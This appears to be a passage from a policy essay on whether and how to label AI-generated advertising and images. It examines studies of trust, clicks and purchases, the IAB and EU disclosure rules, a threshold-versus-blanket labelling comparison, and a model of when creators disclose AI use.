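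If the effect is real, it could apply to a lot of content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded files with standard machine-readable marks, and the platforms labelled only 61% of them. Of the deepfakes experts had identified on sensitive subjects, only 33% carried a platform's label. Anyone who takes a missing label as a sign that a picture is real will often be wrong.

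### Distrust in mixed company

People seem to judge AI content more harshly when they think human work sits beside it. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with Airbnb host profiles. Hosts had written all the profiles themselves, but the researchers told some participants otherwise.

In one experiment, 389 people rated ten host profiles for trustworthiness. Half believed that AI had written every profile, and half that the hosts had. The average rating was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups. In a second experiment, 197 people heard that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that a profile was AI-written, the less they trusted its host.

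In the third experiment, 208 people rated profiles that an earlier group had found either typical of AI or typical of a person. People who thought that hosts had written everything trusted the hosts with AI-like profiles slightly more. Among people who believed the set was mixed, trust in those hosts fell relative to the others, by about 4.4 points when the supposed AI profiles were labeled and about 5 points when people had to guess who wrote each profile. Jakesch and colleagues named this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. One participant thought a host who used AI was a bit lazy, "which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about".

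The experiments are old, and participants had to imagine AI writing that hardly existed in 2019. The researchers also excluded roughly a quarter to a third of their recruits, mostly for careless answers. But the result fits later ones. Wang and colleagues showed readers a label on what looked like ordinary journalism, and Altay and Gilardi showed labelled headlines among unlabelled ones. If a penalty comes mainly from the contrast between AI and human work, it measures how people rank the two and may be a poor guide to how they would judge AI work alone.

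The hosts had written their own profiles, so the label was false and people trusted them less for something they hadn't done. The photographers who complained about Meta's "Made with AI" label were in the same position. Viewers are unlikely to notice such an error. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces that were labeled correctly, labeled wrongly or not labeled. The activity was about the same for real and generated faces but varied with the label. The sample is small, but the viewers probably had only the label to go by.

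Readers can suspect AI use without any label. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon, which doesn't show buyers whether an author used AI. Reviewers suggested in 4.4% of the reviews that AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and 5.7% for gardening books. Sometimes several reviewers of one book gave concrete evidence, such as chatbot answers left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers appeared to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Readers can therefore penalize a human author for suspected AI use in a market with no labels, and labeling other people's books wouldn't necessarily remove the suspicion.

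### Liking a work and guessing who made it

Many Americans predicted in the Pew Research Center's survey that they would like a painting less if they learned AI had made it, and experiments support that prediction. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which people rated the same picture lower for beauty, creativity or worth when they believed a machine had made it. But buyers rarely see a reliable label, so Chen and colleagues studied what people assume without one.

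In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a quiz in which more than 11,000 readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and guessed whether a person had made each one. The typical reader got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Readers then named their favourite picture.

People said their favourite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other readers said so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between readers and between pictures. The gap appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large when AI had made the favourite as when a person had.

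Chen and colleagues consider several explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. The quiz can't distinguish between these explanations, because readers chose a favourite after making all their guesses. In a separate experiment, 230 people rated ten poems and guessed the author of each only after rating it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human author. That fits the second explanation, although something else about a poem, such as a sense that it meant something, could have influenced both answers.

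These findings matter for the shop that sells an AI-generated print of a heron, where someone would have to show that buyers assumed a person had drawn it. People tend to credit pictures they like to a human maker, and buyers presumably like the print. The false belief may therefore be most common among the shop's customers, and a copy test on a general sample of adults could understate it. The evidence is indirect, because quiz readers knew that many of the pictures were AI-generated and had to guess, whereas a shopper may never think about how the print was made.

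The shop also can't assume that people who object to AI art will recognise it and avoid it. In the quiz, the readers most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% among the most enthusiastic, but those who did were more likely to believe that a person had made it. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of readers picked an AI-generated favourite and thought it was human work. A label on the print would have corrected that mistake for the hostile readers, who would probably have wanted to know before paying.

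## How AI labels change clicks and purchases

Someone who says she would like a heron print less if AI had made it may still buy it, so clicks and sales are a better record of what people do. One figure, a 31.5% drop in clicks when AI use is disclosed, has dominated the argument over labels on advertisements.

### The New York and Emory study

The figure comes from *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), by Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University and Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos of Emory University. They compared image ads made by human experts, expert-made ads edited by AI, and ads generated from scratch by AI.

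In the laboratory, fully AI-generated ads evoked more emotion than the experts' ads and were easier to take in at a glance. Ads edited with AI, for example to change a background or a face, seemed less realistic, which lowered people's intention to buy. People also rated the same image lower when they knew AI had made it, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

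The researchers ran the field test on the Google Display Network, which places banner advertisements on websites and apps. The advertisements were for cosmetics and beauty brands, according to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* by Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising software. Ten versions were shown a total of 105,999 times and drew 4,026 clicks.

| Advertisement | Share of impressions that led to a click | Compared with expert-made |
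|---|---|---|
| Expert-made, no label | 3.73% | |
| Fully generated, no label | 4.44% | 19% higher |
| AI involved, with label | 2.56% | 31.5% lower |

The edited advertisements did no better than the experts' originals. Clicks rose by about another 15% when AI also redesigned the product's packaging, but an advertiser could honestly use such an ad only if the product were sold in the new packaging.

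Reports disagree about the baseline for the 31.5% fall in click rate. MediaPost's *IAB* describes it as a cut in the labelled advertisement's own click rate. The Decoder and Dataïads both give the comparison as expert-made advertisements without a label, and the click rates support this. The figure therefore combines the effects of two changes, a different maker and a label. If the labelled rate was the same for edited and fully generated advertisements, the label reduced the click rate of the generated ones by about 42%, from 4.44% to 2.56%. The researchers' abstract gives the fall as "up to 31.5%", so some of their estimates were presumably smaller.

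The accounts also differ slightly on the labels' wording. The Decoder gives them as "AI-generated" and "AI-edited", and Dataïads as "AI-designed" and "AI-generated". Google normally puts its disclosure in a panel that people open from a menu on the ad, and labels the ad itself only where local rules require it. Few people are likely to open that menu, so the 31.5% figure is a poor guide to the panel's effect on an ad's performance.

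### Pictures that look AI-made

In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied how viewers respond to advertisements when they aren't told whether AI was used. The paper is often called the Columbia study, after one researcher's university. Its data come from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites such as MSN, and cover every active English-language advertisement from 3 June to 15 August 2023, with 16.4 billion impressions and 116 million clicks. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for generating pictures.

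Advertisers chose when to use the tool, so a simple comparison could mix up the effect of AI with the effect of the campaigns they used it for. The researchers therefore compared advertisements that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same product and campaign, some with AI-generated pictures and some with human-made ones. This left 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million impressions, a small part of the 16 billion that people usually quote.

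Overall, people clicked on 0.76% of impressions with generated pictures and 0.65% of those with human-made ones, but there was no reliable difference between siblings. The researchers then paid online workers to judge whether each picture was AI-generated, with five people rating each one.

| Who made the picture | Raters thought it human-made or weren't sure | Raters thought it AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
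| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| A person | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Among siblings, when raters were certain that a person had made both pictures, the odds of a click were about a third higher for a generated picture than for a human-made one. The advantage disappeared at about the middle of the rating scale, and past that point generated pictures were less likely to be clicked.

This suggests that people avoid advertisements they take for AI work, but the evidence is indirect. The raters were not the people who saw the advertisements, and nobody asked the viewers what they believed. The raters thought pictures with intense colours looked more AI-made, so some viewers may have been put off by garish colours rather than by AI. Exner and colleagues adjusted for colour and many other visual features, but this can't capture everything that makes a picture look poorly made. Taboola's tool used an early image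 generator, Stable Diffusion 2, but Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), presenting the same project, report that pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

For campaigns meant to produce purchases, Exner and colleagues also checked how often people who clicked went on to buy, and found no significant effect of AI pictures. Their estimate is consistent with anything from 5% lower odds of buying to 46% higher, so a large loss of sales is unlikely, but AI pictures may still have made a difference.

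### A label that raised interest and cut sales

Researchers do not yet seem to have published a field study of advertisements labelled under the laws that took effect in 2026. The best randomised evidence on purchases is slightly older and concerns summaries of customer reviews. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. The average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses that was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human editor, or unlabelled. The groups were similar in size.

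| Label on the summary | Appointments with a dealer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,752 | 70 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |

The AI label brought more people to dealers but nearly halved sales. Choi and colleagues think buyers assume AI has read a great many reviews, so they take both its praise and its criticism more seriously. In their explanation, the praise gets buyers to the dealer, and the criticism matters more when they have to pay. Consistent with this, both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews. The purchase counts are small, so the size of the drop in sales is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone. When the summary listed only strengths, the AI label hardly affected purchases (87 with the label, 85 without) and reduced appointments.

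Labels may affect video differently. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four label formats on 900 Americans and found no harm to the advertisements. The formats included a line of text in the first three seconds and an icon that stayed throughout. MediaScience has an interest in that result because it ran the test with its own AI video platform, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. The result may still be right. People in a test have agreed to watch, whereas someone reading a news site can ignore a banner.

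### Whether lost clicks prove that AI origin is material

In US law, AI origin is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do. In the NYU and Emory test, the expert-made advertisement drew about 37 clicks per 1,000 showings and the AI-labelled one about 26. If the label caused that difference by telling people about AI, then AI origin affected what they did. The test measured responses to real advertisements, so it is better evidence than polls in which people say they want to know. It doesn't matter whether people had good reasons for not clicking, since US law protects even capricious choices.

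Some people may react to an AI label because they infer something false from it. Many readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything, and a shopper who assumes this about a picture of a shampoo bottle may doubt that the bottle exists. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research on brands that used AI-generated models in such ads. A label saying only "AI-generated" did not bring these brands' ratings up to those of brands that used no AI, but adding a sentence saying the system had learned only from licensed photographs of real, diverse people did. The added sentence may have corrected a wrong assumption, or viewers may have liked that the company pays for its photographs.

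Some inferences that viewers draw from an AI label are correct. The NYU and Emory advertisements were for beauty products, so the face or hair shown was partly evidence of what the product does. A viewer who learns that software generated the hair has good reason to expect less from the shampoo. *AI-Generated Advertising* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) describes the argument for disclosure as much stronger when generated content supports a specific product claim, such as better whitening. Part of the fall in clicks on a beauty advertisement may therefore come from viewers learning the kind of fact that deception law protects. A label on the retailer's accurate sofa image may not reduce clicks as much.

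It is also possible that any notice would have put people off, since a line of text takes up space on a small banner and may look like a warning. The car experiment is evidence against this, because sales didn't fall when the label named a human editor. But a label stands out less on a long product page than on a banner. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) included a "human made" label in laboratory tests of image and video advertisements. Field studies of advertisements need a similar comparison.

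Finally, a label can reduce clicks without reducing purchases. Suppose that 100,000 people see each advertisement, that 3,730 click on the unlabeled one and 2,560 on the labeled one, and that 50 buy in both cases. The label has then turned away 1,170 people who would not have bought anything. An American advertiser could fairly argue that not knowing about the AI use changed nobody's choice of product, although the FTC's wording also covers consumers' conduct. That argument is weaker in the EU, where the Court of Justice has treated entering a shop as a transactional decision. Clicking through to a product page is the closest online equivalent.

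Lost clicks are therefore enough to rebut an advertiser's claim that nobody cares about AI, but they don't establish that AI origin is material. Even if it were material, an unlabelled picture would be deceptive only if viewers also wrongly believed that nobody had used AI.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The furniture retailer could test its accurate sofa picture with five versions of the same advertisement, each shown to a random group of people.

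| Version | Text beside the picture |
|---|---|
| Blank | None |
| Date | "Advertisement made in 2026" |
| AI | "Picture made with AI" |
| Date and check | "Advertisement made in 2026. We checked the sofa shown against the real one." |
| AI and check | "Picture made with AI. We checked the sofa shown against the real one." |

Comparing Blank with Date would show the effect of having any notice. Comparing Date with AI would show the added effect of mentioning AI, including any wrong conclusions people draw about the sofa. The last two versions both reassure shoppers about the sofa, so the difference between them would be the best estimate of how people react to the AI itself. Shoppers who don't believe the reassurance would still distort that estimate, so the retailer should also ask a sample from each group whether they expect the real sofa to differ from the picture, and how they think the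 shop made the picture.

The retailer would have to stop the platform from targeting each version at the people most likely to click on it. Exner and colleagues acknowledge that results from an advertising platform normally combine the effect of the picture with the effect of the targeting.

The experiment should also count sales and returns, which takes far more viewers than counting clicks. Suppose that 3.73% of viewers click on the blank version, as they did on the expert-made advertisements, and that 2% of those who click then buy (an invented figure). With 80% power, detecting a fall of one fifth in clicks takes about 9,100 viewers per version. Detecting a fall of one fifth in sales takes about 470,000 per version, or more than 2.3 million for all five. Most shops could not reach that many people, but a large platform easily could.

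If sales were clearly lower with "AI and check" than with "Date and check", the picture's origin would be material to that audience. If the gap disappeared, the retailer would know that its label needed better wording.

### Advertisers' interest in the figure

The IAB, whose members would bear the loss from labels, relies on the 31.5% figure in the second version of its framework. It accepts that loss where AI could mislead people, but argues that labeling harmless uses "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers", according to MediaPost. In a survey reported by PPC Land, 72% of advertisers wanted industry standards for disclosure, but only 17% thought every use of AI needed it.

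The 31.5% figure is awkward for advertisers who oppose labels because it is also their opponents' best evidence. An advertiser can't easily argue both that labels drive customers away and that customers don't care about AI. It can argue that labels mislead people, or that any notice would do the same damage, but it would need other evidence because the 31.5% figure doesn't establish either claim. A lost click also isn't always a loss to the public, since someone who skips an advertisement after learning that the glossy hair in it isn't real has benefited from the label.

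Advice based on the Columbia study raises a similar difficulty. MSI's *Sibling Rivalry*, a summary for marketers, suggests scoring pictures for how AI-made they look, so that advertisers can predict and reduce the penalty before a campaign starts. An advertiser that follows this advice and keeps the pictures most likely to pass as human work creates a record that it expected viewers' beliefs about AI to affect clicks. Kraft's internal documents on calcium harmed Kraft in a similar way. The advertiser could answer that it only wanted attractive pictures, which may well be true.

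The IAB's plan for adopting its framework includes pilots in which companies measure whether people notice labels and how labels affect clicks and sales. PPC Land's account of the pilots doesn't mention asking viewers what they believed about the advertisement. Without that question, a company could learn how many customers it lost by adding a label, but not whether those customers would have been mistaken about the advertisement without it.

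## Labelling everything or labelling what misleads

A label on the retailer's accurate sofa picture may turn shoppers away without correcting any mistake. Advertising bodies therefore want labels only on AI use that misleads people. Supporters of blanket labelling answer that advertisers shouldn't decide which uses mislead. The IAB's AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework is the most detailed attempt so far to apply a materiality test to advertisements.

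### The IAB's test

The IAB framework covers paid, sponsored and brand-controlled content. It leaves out news, entertainment and ordinary social media posts unless an advertiser reuses them. The IAB treats AI use as material if it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-created. PPC Land (2026) gives the three criteria that reviewers apply under version 2. *Deception potential* is whether the content could mislead a reasonable consumer about its nature, origin or authenticity. *Material impact* is whether AI affects how the advertisement presents the product, its performance or other people's approval of it, in ways that influence what people buy. *Expectation alignment* is whether the content falls outside what consumers would reasonably expect of ordinary advertising production.

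The three criteria lead to different conclusions about the accurate sofa picture. It could mislead some shoppers into thinking it is a photograph, but the sofa looks just like the real one, so that mistake is unlikely to influence what they buy. Shoppers also expect a shop to stage and retouch its pictures, though perhaps not to generate the sofa. The picture doesn't need a label if an advertisement must meet all three criteria to require one, but if one criterion is enough, nearly every realistic generated picture needs a label.

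Reviewers will seldom have to settle this, because the IAB also lists what needs a label. The list covers images and videos generated from prompts, unless they are obviously unrealistic, and photorealistic generated people in leading roles. It also covers a dead person's voice or likeness, even if the estate agrees, and a replica of a living person in events that never happened. Chatbots in advertisements need a label if people could mistake them for human staff.

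The IAB's other list exempts routine post-production, cartoon characters, generic synthetic voices, background music, generated faces in a crowd, nearly all text, and authorised replicas of living people in ordinary endorsements. For edits, the IAB compares AI with older tools. If a car company could use conventional effects software to remove the safety rigging from a stunt without disclosing it, the company need not disclose using AI to do the same, unless the change risks misleading people.

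According to Marketing Dive, version 2 keeps the first version's recommendations and adds material on the laws that have since taken effect. It also has a harder example about the racing champion. This time he really won the race and authorised the clone of his voice, but the clone describes the race as though he had recorded the words at the track that day. The IAB requires a label because listeners could mistake the re-creation for a recording. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the sandpaper case.

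### Where the lists depart from the test

The accurate sofa picture needs a label under the IAB's lists because software generated it from a prompt. The framework would not require a label if a designer had built the same picture in conventional 3D software, although shoppers would see the same image and make the same mistake about it.

A practical reason for treating prompts differently is that an image generator creates the product as well as the room, and can get a seat's depth wrong without anyone noticing. A designer who works from the manufacturer's measurements is less likely to make that mistake. But this is a reason to check the picture against the sofa, and shoppers can't tell from a label reading "AI-generated image" whether anyone has.

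The lists treat celebrity replicas more leniently than the test does. In AdExchanger's example, a clothing brand could run an unlabelled ad in which an authorised likeness of Taylor Swift says how much she loves its clothes. The ad would need a label if the likeness falsely claimed that she had worn them at her last concert. Viewers who know that Swift was paid may still believe she turned up, read the words and was willing to say them. But an authorised clone can deliver a line she has never seen, depending on what she signed.

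The IAB's definition of materiality also mentions what is "human-created", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for text. A company might publish a "letter from our founder" that a language model wrote and the founder never read. Readers would think the founder wrote it, and some would trust it for that reason. The exemption may not cover this letter, because the IAB's press release for version 2 describes the exempt uses as ones that shouldn't "automatically" require labels (IAB, 2026). A reviewer would have to remember that the materiality test can override the list of exempt uses.

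Even with the lists, reviewers can disagree. Caroline Giegerich, who led the IAB's working group, discussed one example with AdExchanger: an AI-generated image of a celebrity drinking Starbucks coffee when the real person despises Starbucks. She said three reviewers could have three different views on whether this is deception. US law is clearer than her answer suggests, since an advertiser may not represent that an endorser uses a product when the endorser doesn't. Reviewers could reasonably disagree only about whether the image implies that the celebrity drinks Starbucks.

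### Other advertising bodies

The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA) represents industry associations and 28 national bodies that enforce advertising codes. In November 2025, while the EU was preparing its rules, EASA (2025) proposed a narrow reading of Article 50. Under this reading, a realistic picture would be a deep fake only if viewers could identify a particular person, object or place in it. Advertising text would fall outside the rule, and advertisements with deep fakes would count as evidently creative works, which need only a discreet disclosure.

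The European Commission decided against EASA on each point in its guidelines, and in July 2026 EASA (2026) was still calling for transparency standards specific to advertising.

In *Beyond Simple Labelling*, written for the International Council for Advertising Self-Regulation (ICAS), Shek argues that because advertisements can mislead people without AI and be accurate with it, a special rule for AI makes sense only if AI raises a problem that existing law can't handle. Shek accepts that generative AI needs less skill than CGI and produces convincing pictures much faster, but thinks regulators should respond to the risk of each use.

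The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which represents large brands, would require a label when AI materially shapes what someone believes about a product, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*. The accurate sofa picture would need no label, so the WFA's position is closer to a materiality test than the IAB's. ICAS reports that it and the WFA wrote guidance covering people, product images, audio, backgrounds and copy. The International Chamber of Commerce advises that advertisers need no permission to use generated people who resemble nobody real, but may need a disclaimer if those people seem to endorse the product, according to Mondaq's *ICC Releases Guidance About the Use of AI in Advertising*.

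This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bodies share members, staff and interests. Shek works for the UK's Advertising Association and is EASA's industry vice-chair, and the IAB cites the ICAS paper to support its own approach. The IAB also tells its members that early adoption of the framework will help them "avoid regulatory mandates". The arguments may still be right, but they need to be judged separately from the endorsements.

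### Six cases under four rules

The table assumes that every claim about the product is true and that the advertiser knows how it made the content.

| Advertisement | US deception law | IAB framework | EU, Article 50 | New York's synthetic performer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate furniture picture generated from a prompt | No label | Label | Probably no label | No label |
| Real bottle on a generated background | No label | No label | No label | No label |
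| Photorealistic generated influencer | Usually no label for modelling clothes, but no invented experiences | Label | Label, on the Commission's reading | Label |
| Authorised clone of a celebrity's voice reading an endorsement | No label if she holds the opinion | No label | Label | No label |
| Dead celebrity's voice, with the estate's permission | Depends on what listeners believe | Label | Label | No label |
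| AI-drafted product text | No label | No label | No label, except for some unreviewed text on matters of public interest | No label |

The four rules agree only about the bottle. For the furniture, the IAB's rule is the strictest because it alone treats generation from a prompt as enough to require disclosure. It is odd that a trade body opposed to blanket labelling has a stricter rule for accurate product pictures than the EU probably does.

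Three of the four rules require a label for the influencer however much she influences her followers, so advertisers don't have to guess. Under the fourth, US deception law, the FTC would have to show that followers think she is real and that this is likely to affect what they do. That is easy if she claims to have used a face cream and harder if she only wears a jacket. But a label may not be enough for the face cream claim. According to Loeb & Loeb, people who see an AI disclaimer in fine print may still believe that a real customer used the product.

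New York and the EU differ over the AI-generated voice of a celebrity who has consented to its use, because New York's law covers only invented performers. Her consent protects her from misuse of her voice, but listeners could still think she spoke the words. The IAB acknowledges the conflict and tells advertisers in the EU to follow the stricter rule, according to PPC Land. South Korea, Vietnam and India don't recognise the IAB's exemption for endorsements either.

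The IAB requires a label when an ad uses AI to recreate a dead celebrity, whether or not the ad is likely to mislead people, which would matter under US law. If an actor who died in 1960 praises a phone, hardly anyone will think he recorded the line. If a singer who died last spring praises the same phone, many listeners may think she did, and may trust the endorsement because of it. Requiring the same label for both avoids an argument over how many listeners know that someone has died, but some labels will repeat what people already know.

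Advertisers running one campaign in several countries may not use these exemptions much. Giegerich told AdExchanger that advertisers often default to the most restrictive rule. A company that does so would label the furniture, the influencer, the clone and the dead celebrity everywhere. Advertisers can therefore end up labelling far more than a country's threshold requires.

### The case for labelling everything

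A blanket rule depends only on how content was made or edited, so the retailer that generated the sofa picture can decide whether to say so without surveying 600 shoppers about what they believe. A junior designer could apply the rule, and a regulator could check compliance against the project files.

Labelling everything is simple only if AI use is easy to define. In a March 2026 survey cited by PPC Land, 91% of advertisers were using AI to develop creative work or planned to. If noise removal and spelling correction count, almost every advertisement will need a label. If they don't, the rule needs a line between light and heavy use, and people will argue about where it falls. Those arguments are easier to settle than arguments about what audiences believe, because a record of the edits can show what the software did.

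The IAB has its own way to check decisions, in which advertisers would record in each file's metadata whether the AI use met the threshold and whether they applied a label. An auditor could then catch an advertiser who recorded that a label was necessary but left it off. The metadata wouldn't reveal an advertiser who wrongly decided that the advertisement was harmless, because the two entries would be consistent.

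The remaining objection is that advertisers are judging their own case. In Beet.TV's *IAB's Caroline Giegerich* (2026), Giegerich said that labelling everything "could actually hurt advertisers because you're highlighting AI use". Companies that expect a label to hurt them are likely to decide close cases against labelling, even when they are honest.

A defender of the threshold can reply that advertisers already judge whether their other claims are misleading, and that customers, competitors and regulators challenge them afterwards. This works when buyers find out they were misled. People who ordered the robot puppy Wuffy complained when they received a squeaky toy. But a traveller who books the resort because of its AI-generated family may never find out that the family doesn't exist, so she wouldn't know to complain. Challenging claims afterwards therefore works least well for false beliefs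 about how an advertiser made something, which are the beliefs AI labels address.

Blanket labelling also serves people who care how something was made. A buyer who wants a hand-drawn print of a heron doesn't have to prove that her reasons are good or that most buyers share them. If only misleading content needs a label, she depends on a reviewer, who may consider the print harmless because it looks exactly as shown.

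But a general label helps her less than it seems to, because "Made with AI" could mean that software drew the heron or that an artist drew it and used software to clean the scan. Giegerich makes a similar point against universal labels, which she thinks could mislead people about how much work a person did. Sellers of hand-drawn prints could instead advertise them as hand-drawn, and the law would treat a false promise as an express claim. This would give the buyer a more precise answer, but it would put the burden on artists who don't use AI, and she couldn't tell an artist who forgot to say so from a shop that generates its prints.

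### The case for a threshold

The industry's main argument is *label fatigue*: people stop noticing a label they see everywhere. EASA predicted in its submission that labelling everything would inform the average consumer no better than having no label. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, made the same argument about warnings in a letter on the EU's draft guidelines (EBU, 2026). The EBU asked the Commission to exclude fictional content that doesn't deceive anyone.

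This is plausible, but EASA cites no study for its prediction, and the best experiments on AI labels show people a label only once, so they can't reveal fatigue. The prediction also assumes that a label is a warning. Every packet of biscuits lists its ingredients. Most shoppers ignore the list, but someone with a nut allergy reads it each time. AI labels could work the same way for people who care about AI use, but they would have to be as specific as an ingredients list, for example by stating that software generated the fashion model but not the coat.

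A second argument is that labels penalise accurate advertisements by reducing their clicks. But the studies behind this argument compared labelled content with unlabelled content. In the Airbnb experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, readers trusted hosts less when they suspected AI writing, but only if they thought the set mixed AI and human writing. An honest retailer might therefore lose fewer clicks from its label if nearly every advertisement carried one. Advertisers who still use cameras would gain an advantage, which supporters of blanket labelling might think they deserve.

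Blanket labelling is cheaper to administer because software can add the same line to every file, whereas a threshold needs trained reviewers. The IAB suggests a programme of up to 24 months that includes appointing a disclosure lead, training several departments and adding a short checklist before each launch. It cites a Cadbury campaign in India that produced 130,000 personalised videos, too many for any team to review one by one. In version 2, the IAB would let advertisers set the rules in advance and have the generating system apply them to each video. The threshold would then save advertisers money mainly by preserving clicks they would lose with a label.

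The IAB and EASA also cite the implied-truth effect as an argument against over-labelling. EASA adds that malicious advertisers could exploit the effect. There is little evidence that AI labels produce this effect. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, also mention a 2023 study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility.

If the effect is real, it also counts against a threshold, probably more than against a blanket rule. Under a threshold, viewers could fairly infer from a missing label, as from a missing fact-check warning, that somebody had considered the advertisement and found it harmless. Under a blanket rule, they could infer only that nobody had used AI. Both inferences will sometimes be wrong, but wrongly believing that someone has checked an advertisement is more dangerous.

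### An example with 1,000 advertisements

Suppose companies publish 1,000 advertisements made with generative AI. In 80 of them, viewers are wrong about something that matters to their choice, and a label would correct them. For example, they may trust the taste of a generated influencer because they think she is a real woman. The other 920 mislead nobody about anything important. The numbers are invented, and they leave out advertisements that misrepresent the product, because a label wouldn't correct the misrepresentation.

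Suppose advertisers working under a threshold fail to recognise a quarter of the misleading advertisements. The last row adds the IAB's prompt rule and assumes the rule catches 300 harmless pictures like the sofa.

| Rule | Labels | Labels that correct an important mistake | Misleading advertisements with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket, everyone complies | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 0 |
| Threshold, no errors | 80 | 80 (100%) | 0 |
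| Threshold, a quarter missed | 60 | 60 (100%) | 20 |
| Threshold, a quarter missed, plus the prompt rule | 360 | 60 (17%) | 20 |

Under the blanket rule, 92% of labels point to nothing that matters, which gives viewers a good reason to ignore them. Under the threshold with errors, every label is worth reading, but 20 misleading advertisements go unlabelled. The prompt rule loses most of the threshold's advantage and still labels none of those 20.

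Fatigue and misjudgement can be weighed against each other. Let B be the share of viewers who notice and understand a label under the blanket rule, and T the share who do so under the threshold. The blanket rule corrects viewers of 80 × B misleading advertisements, on average, and the threshold corrects viewers of 60 × T. The blanket rule does better if

80 × B > 60 × T, or B / T > 0.75

The threshold protects more people than labelling everything only if fatigue cuts a label's effect by a larger proportion than the share of misleading advertisements that advertisers miss. If they miss a quarter, for example, fatigue has to cut the effect by more than a quarter. Neither figure seems to be known for AI labels on advertisements. The IAB's planned pilots could help measure how many people notice labels, but someone other than the advertisers would have to review the unlabelled advertisements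 to find how many misleading ones the advertisers missed.

The comparison also depends on which advertisements go unlabelled. Honest reviewers will mostly miss borderline cases that mislead few people, so missing 20 might do little harm. But reviewers thinking about lost sales will tend to miss the advertisements that most need a label, the ones whose viewers would react most strongly to the truth.

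The blanket rule catches the 20 misleading advertisements that the threshold misses, but it also labels 920 harmless ones, or 46 for each extra misleading one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what is being advertised. For sofas it seems excessive. In a category where 400 of every 1,000 advertisements mislead, perhaps miracle cures fronted by invented doctors, a threshold with the same error rate would miss 100. A blanket rule would catch those 100 and label 600 harmless advertisements, or six for each extra misleading one. A rule that labels everything in a few risky categories could therefore make sense even if labelling all advertisements doesn't.

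With no labels, 8% of the advertisements mislead. Under the threshold with errors, 20 of the 940 unlabelled advertisements do, or about 2%. The implied truth effect, in which viewers trust unlabelled advertisements more, is therefore mostly justified, although the 20 misleading ones without labels also receive undeserved trust.

### When creators tell the truth about AI

The blanket row in the table assumes that everyone complies, but companies that expect disclosure to reduce their sales have a reason not to. Wu and colleagues modelled this choice mathematically for a platform like YouTube, where creators share revenue with the platform. They didn't test the model on data, and it describes only how people would behave if they maximised their income.

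In the model, a creator can make something by hand or use AI, which costs less. Work made by hand has a value of 1, and AI work has a value of v, which may be higher or lower than 1. Viewers who see an AI label value the work at a fraction, f, of what they otherwise would. This fraction ranges from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences mind AI much more than others.

If the platform requires disclosure, a creator who uses AI can admit it and receive f × v. Or she can hide it and hope that the platform's detector misses it. The detector is right with probability β. If it catches her, viewers apply the AI discount and a further discount, k, for having hidden it, and the platform imposes a penalty, p. On average, hiding it brings in

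β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v

The production cost is the same whether or not she discloses, so she tells the truth if f × v is at least as large as this amount. Rearranged, the condition is

f ≥ [(1 − β) × v − β × p] / [v × (1 − β × k)]

One example in the paper uses a detector that is right 60% of the time and a k of 0.8, meaning viewers take off another fifth when they catch someone hiding AI use. With no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.52, or about 0.77. A creator then admits to using AI only if the label lowers the work's value by less than 23%.

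An advertiser facing the 31.5% fall in clicks from the NYU and Emory study would keep 68.5% of its clicks by disclosing, so it would hide the AI. The comparison is rough, since clicks aren't the same as value and the figure doesn't isolate the label's effect. If the AI work is worth as much as handmade work, a penalty of about 7% of its value would be enough to make this advertiser disclose. Better detection has a larger effect. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the advertiser would disclose without any penalty, even if the label cut the work's value by 60%.

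In the model, creators can work by hand, use AI and hide it, or use AI and disclose it. When all three occur, creators whose audiences mind AI most work by hand, those in the middle hide their AI use, and those whose audiences hardly mind disclose it. As AI improves, creators in the model stop working by hand, and those with the most hostile audiences hide their AI use instead, so the people who most want to know about it are not told. This weakens the claim that a blanket disclosure rule respects people's preferences about how content is made, at least where detection is poor and penalties are low.

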